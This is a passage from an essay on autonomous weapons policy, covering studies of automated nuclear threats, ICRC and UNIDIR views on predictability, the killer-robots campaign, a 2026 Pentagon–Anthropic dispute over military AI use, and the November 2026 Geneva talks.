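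Governments might also take people out of the loop on purpose, because doing so would frighten an adversary. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea for nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would ruin the country that made it, because its leaders could change their minds. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, since a computer programmed to launch would not call off the launch unless someone had programmed it to.

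Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments on a sample of British members of parliament and two representative samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against giving certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly assigned the type of threat. Some threats were ambiguous, some explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons, and some also said that an automated system would launch them.

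Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable than the ambiguous one and made participants more willing to give in. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and limit their conclusion to a narrow set of circumstances. Automated threats also had a drawback for the country making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending.

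Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use more likely when the threat was automated, but members of parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this belief might put governments off building an automated system, or it might make the threat more effective, because the threat is meant to make the other side fear that things will get out of hand. A hypothetical story can't show how anyone would behave in a real crisis, but it does suggest that a government could exploit some of the fear of uncontrollable machines.

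The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Its system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and then checked whether the country's leaders could still communicate. If they couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, which left the last step to a person.

### When opacity is a good reason for a rule

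None of the documented cases required a machine with its own aims, but some would have been less likely if people had better understood how their systems would behave. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, based part of its position on this lack of understanding. In May 2021 it called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently understand, predict and explain" when they design or use them.

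The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can do neither. This argument would also apply to a weapon without AI, such as a mine that anyone might step on.

The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, mainly on ethical grounds, and to restrict the others. The restrictions would limit what kinds of target a weapon could attack, where and for how long it could operate, and its use where civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. Better interpretability might eventually allow weapons to meet the rule about predictability, but it would not affect the objection to machines that target people.

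*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, distinguishes predictability, which concerns what a system will do, from understandability, which concerns why it does it. The ICRC's wording combines the two. A trained network could correctly identify the same model of tank thousands of times even though nobody knows which features it uses.

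Even an army that only needs a weapon to be predictable has reason to understand how it works, because wars take place in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose a classifier has identified tanks in a desert 10,000 times without a mistake, and a commander wants to use it in a snowy town. If engineers know that it recognises the shape of the turret, they can work out that a light fall of snow should matter little. If it has been recognising tracks in the sand, it may miss the tanks or mistake a snowplough for one. Without knowing which feature it uses, the commander has only the desert record to go on. Parnas made much the same complaint about a missile defence that nobody could rehearse.

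Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives another reason, arguing that opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable. This is plausible for an operator who had good grounds to expect a different result, but less convincing for a commander who knew that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable and chose to use it anyway.

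The problem with such rules is the word "sufficiently". Armies already rely on soldiers whose decisions nobody can fully predict, and no weapon performs identically in all weather. A government could set the standard wherever it liked and keep its test results secret, and the Kargu-2 case shows how little outsiders can establish afterwards. The limits on area, time and targets are easier to check, and don't require anyone to understand how the weapon works internally. A machine that may only attack ships in a particular stretch of sea for two hours can do only limited damage, even if its makers don't understand it.

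### Campaigners and science fiction

The public debate began with a more dramatic danger than misidentified lorries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which started in 2013, chose a name that suggests a film, and its leaders sometimes drew on science fiction themselves. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published articles in 2014 titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Critics had already objected, including Gregory McNeal in a 2013 Forbes column called "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme".

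Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied what such stories did inside the campaign by interviewing leading campaigners in depth and attending important campaign events. Many scholars had claimed that popular culture affects world politics, but few had observed this directly. She focused on what political scientists call constitutive effects, in which stories shape what people understand an issue to be, without necessarily causing a particular decision. For example, a diplomat who has seen *The Terminator* may quickly grasp what "a weapon that chooses its own targets" means, but may also assume that such a weapon is a humanoid robot.

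This is a better way to study campaigners than the surveys, because it follows the people who write the proposals. But campaigners have a stake in how others see their use of fiction, and interviews can't reveal what the campaign would have asked for without those films. Its main demand suggests that the films didn't determine the remedy, even if they drew attention to the subject. Campaigners asked for human control over the use of force, which would address a misidentified school bus as much as a rebellion.

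Not every rule about human control came from fear of killer robots. On 21 November 2012, the Pentagon issued a directive that required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch had published its first major report against such weapons two days earlier, so officials must have been working on the directive before the report came out.

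### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to Human Rights Watch, a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up the use of AI apparently removed that requirement. The Pentagon also wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's reason was that current AI is too unreliable, which had little to do with machines that rebel. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons lacked the judgement of trained troops and needed safeguards that didn't yet exist. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.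 Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

Anthropic said the new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He quickly signed a contract with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

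The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

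The judges and Amodei both feared a system that would not do what its users expected, which is the question UNIDIR calls predictability. Amodei feared that a model might attack the wrong thing, and the judges feared that it might stop when soldiers needed it. Each side also had its own interests. The Pentagon wanted freedom to act, and Anthropic may benefit from a reputation for caution, although the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

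Anthropic's refusal would not have prevented the Minab strike. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses of Claude that the company supported. Maven's proposals to human officers were the kind of use Anthropic permitted, whether or not Claude had any part in that attack.

### The Geneva decision and the charge of distraction

On 21 November 2026, the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a rulebook to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, but the countries did not agree to start them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted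 negotiations to begin in 2026.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn, who runs a group that promotes international law, complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". ABC News reports that most of the countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

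Public fear therefore had little influence on the most important decision, whether to ban autonomous weapons. Majorities in most of the countries that Ipsos polled oppose the weapons, and Pope Leo XIV has called for urgent action, but two military powers that want fewer restrictions on developing them were able to hold out against everyone else. Thirteen years of talks have not produced a ban, which is evidence against the worry that fear of *The Terminator* will push governments into banning useful weapons.

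Some critics of the phrase "killer robots" worry instead that it directs attention to the wrong machines. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, which excludes decision support as long as an officer approves each strike, even if she approves one every 90 seconds. Armed forces used decision support on a large scale in Iran, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could have been in force on 28 February without changing how the Americans chose their targets. In *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, Travers (2026) asked before the conference what its work would mean for protecting civilians from "algorithmic warfare" more broadly.

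The campaigners reply that they put human control on the agenda when few governments were discussing it. In 2013 the British group Article 36 argued that people should keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and diplomats have debated the phrase ever since. A campaign about databases and staffing levels would probably have drawn less diplomatic attention. During the Geneva conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, but the phrase is broad enough to cover an officer who approves targets too quickly to check them.

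Both sides have a point, but the charge needs evidence that decision support would have received more attention if people had worried less about killer robots. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in individual readers, and governments have discussed both. In 2023, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which includes training staff to reduce automation bias. The declaration did not prevent the failures at Minab, but it shows that those governments had noticed the problem of automation bias.

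The criticism is stronger when applied to the content of the rules than to the amount of attention. Negotiators have spent years on whether a human must approve an attack, and much less time on what that human must be able to do. A useful rule for an officer using Maven would specify how recent the information must be, how much time she has to check it, what she can compare it with, and whether she can refuse without slowing down everyone else. The people who planned the strike on Minab could have met a rule that required only human approval without ever seeing the analyst's note.
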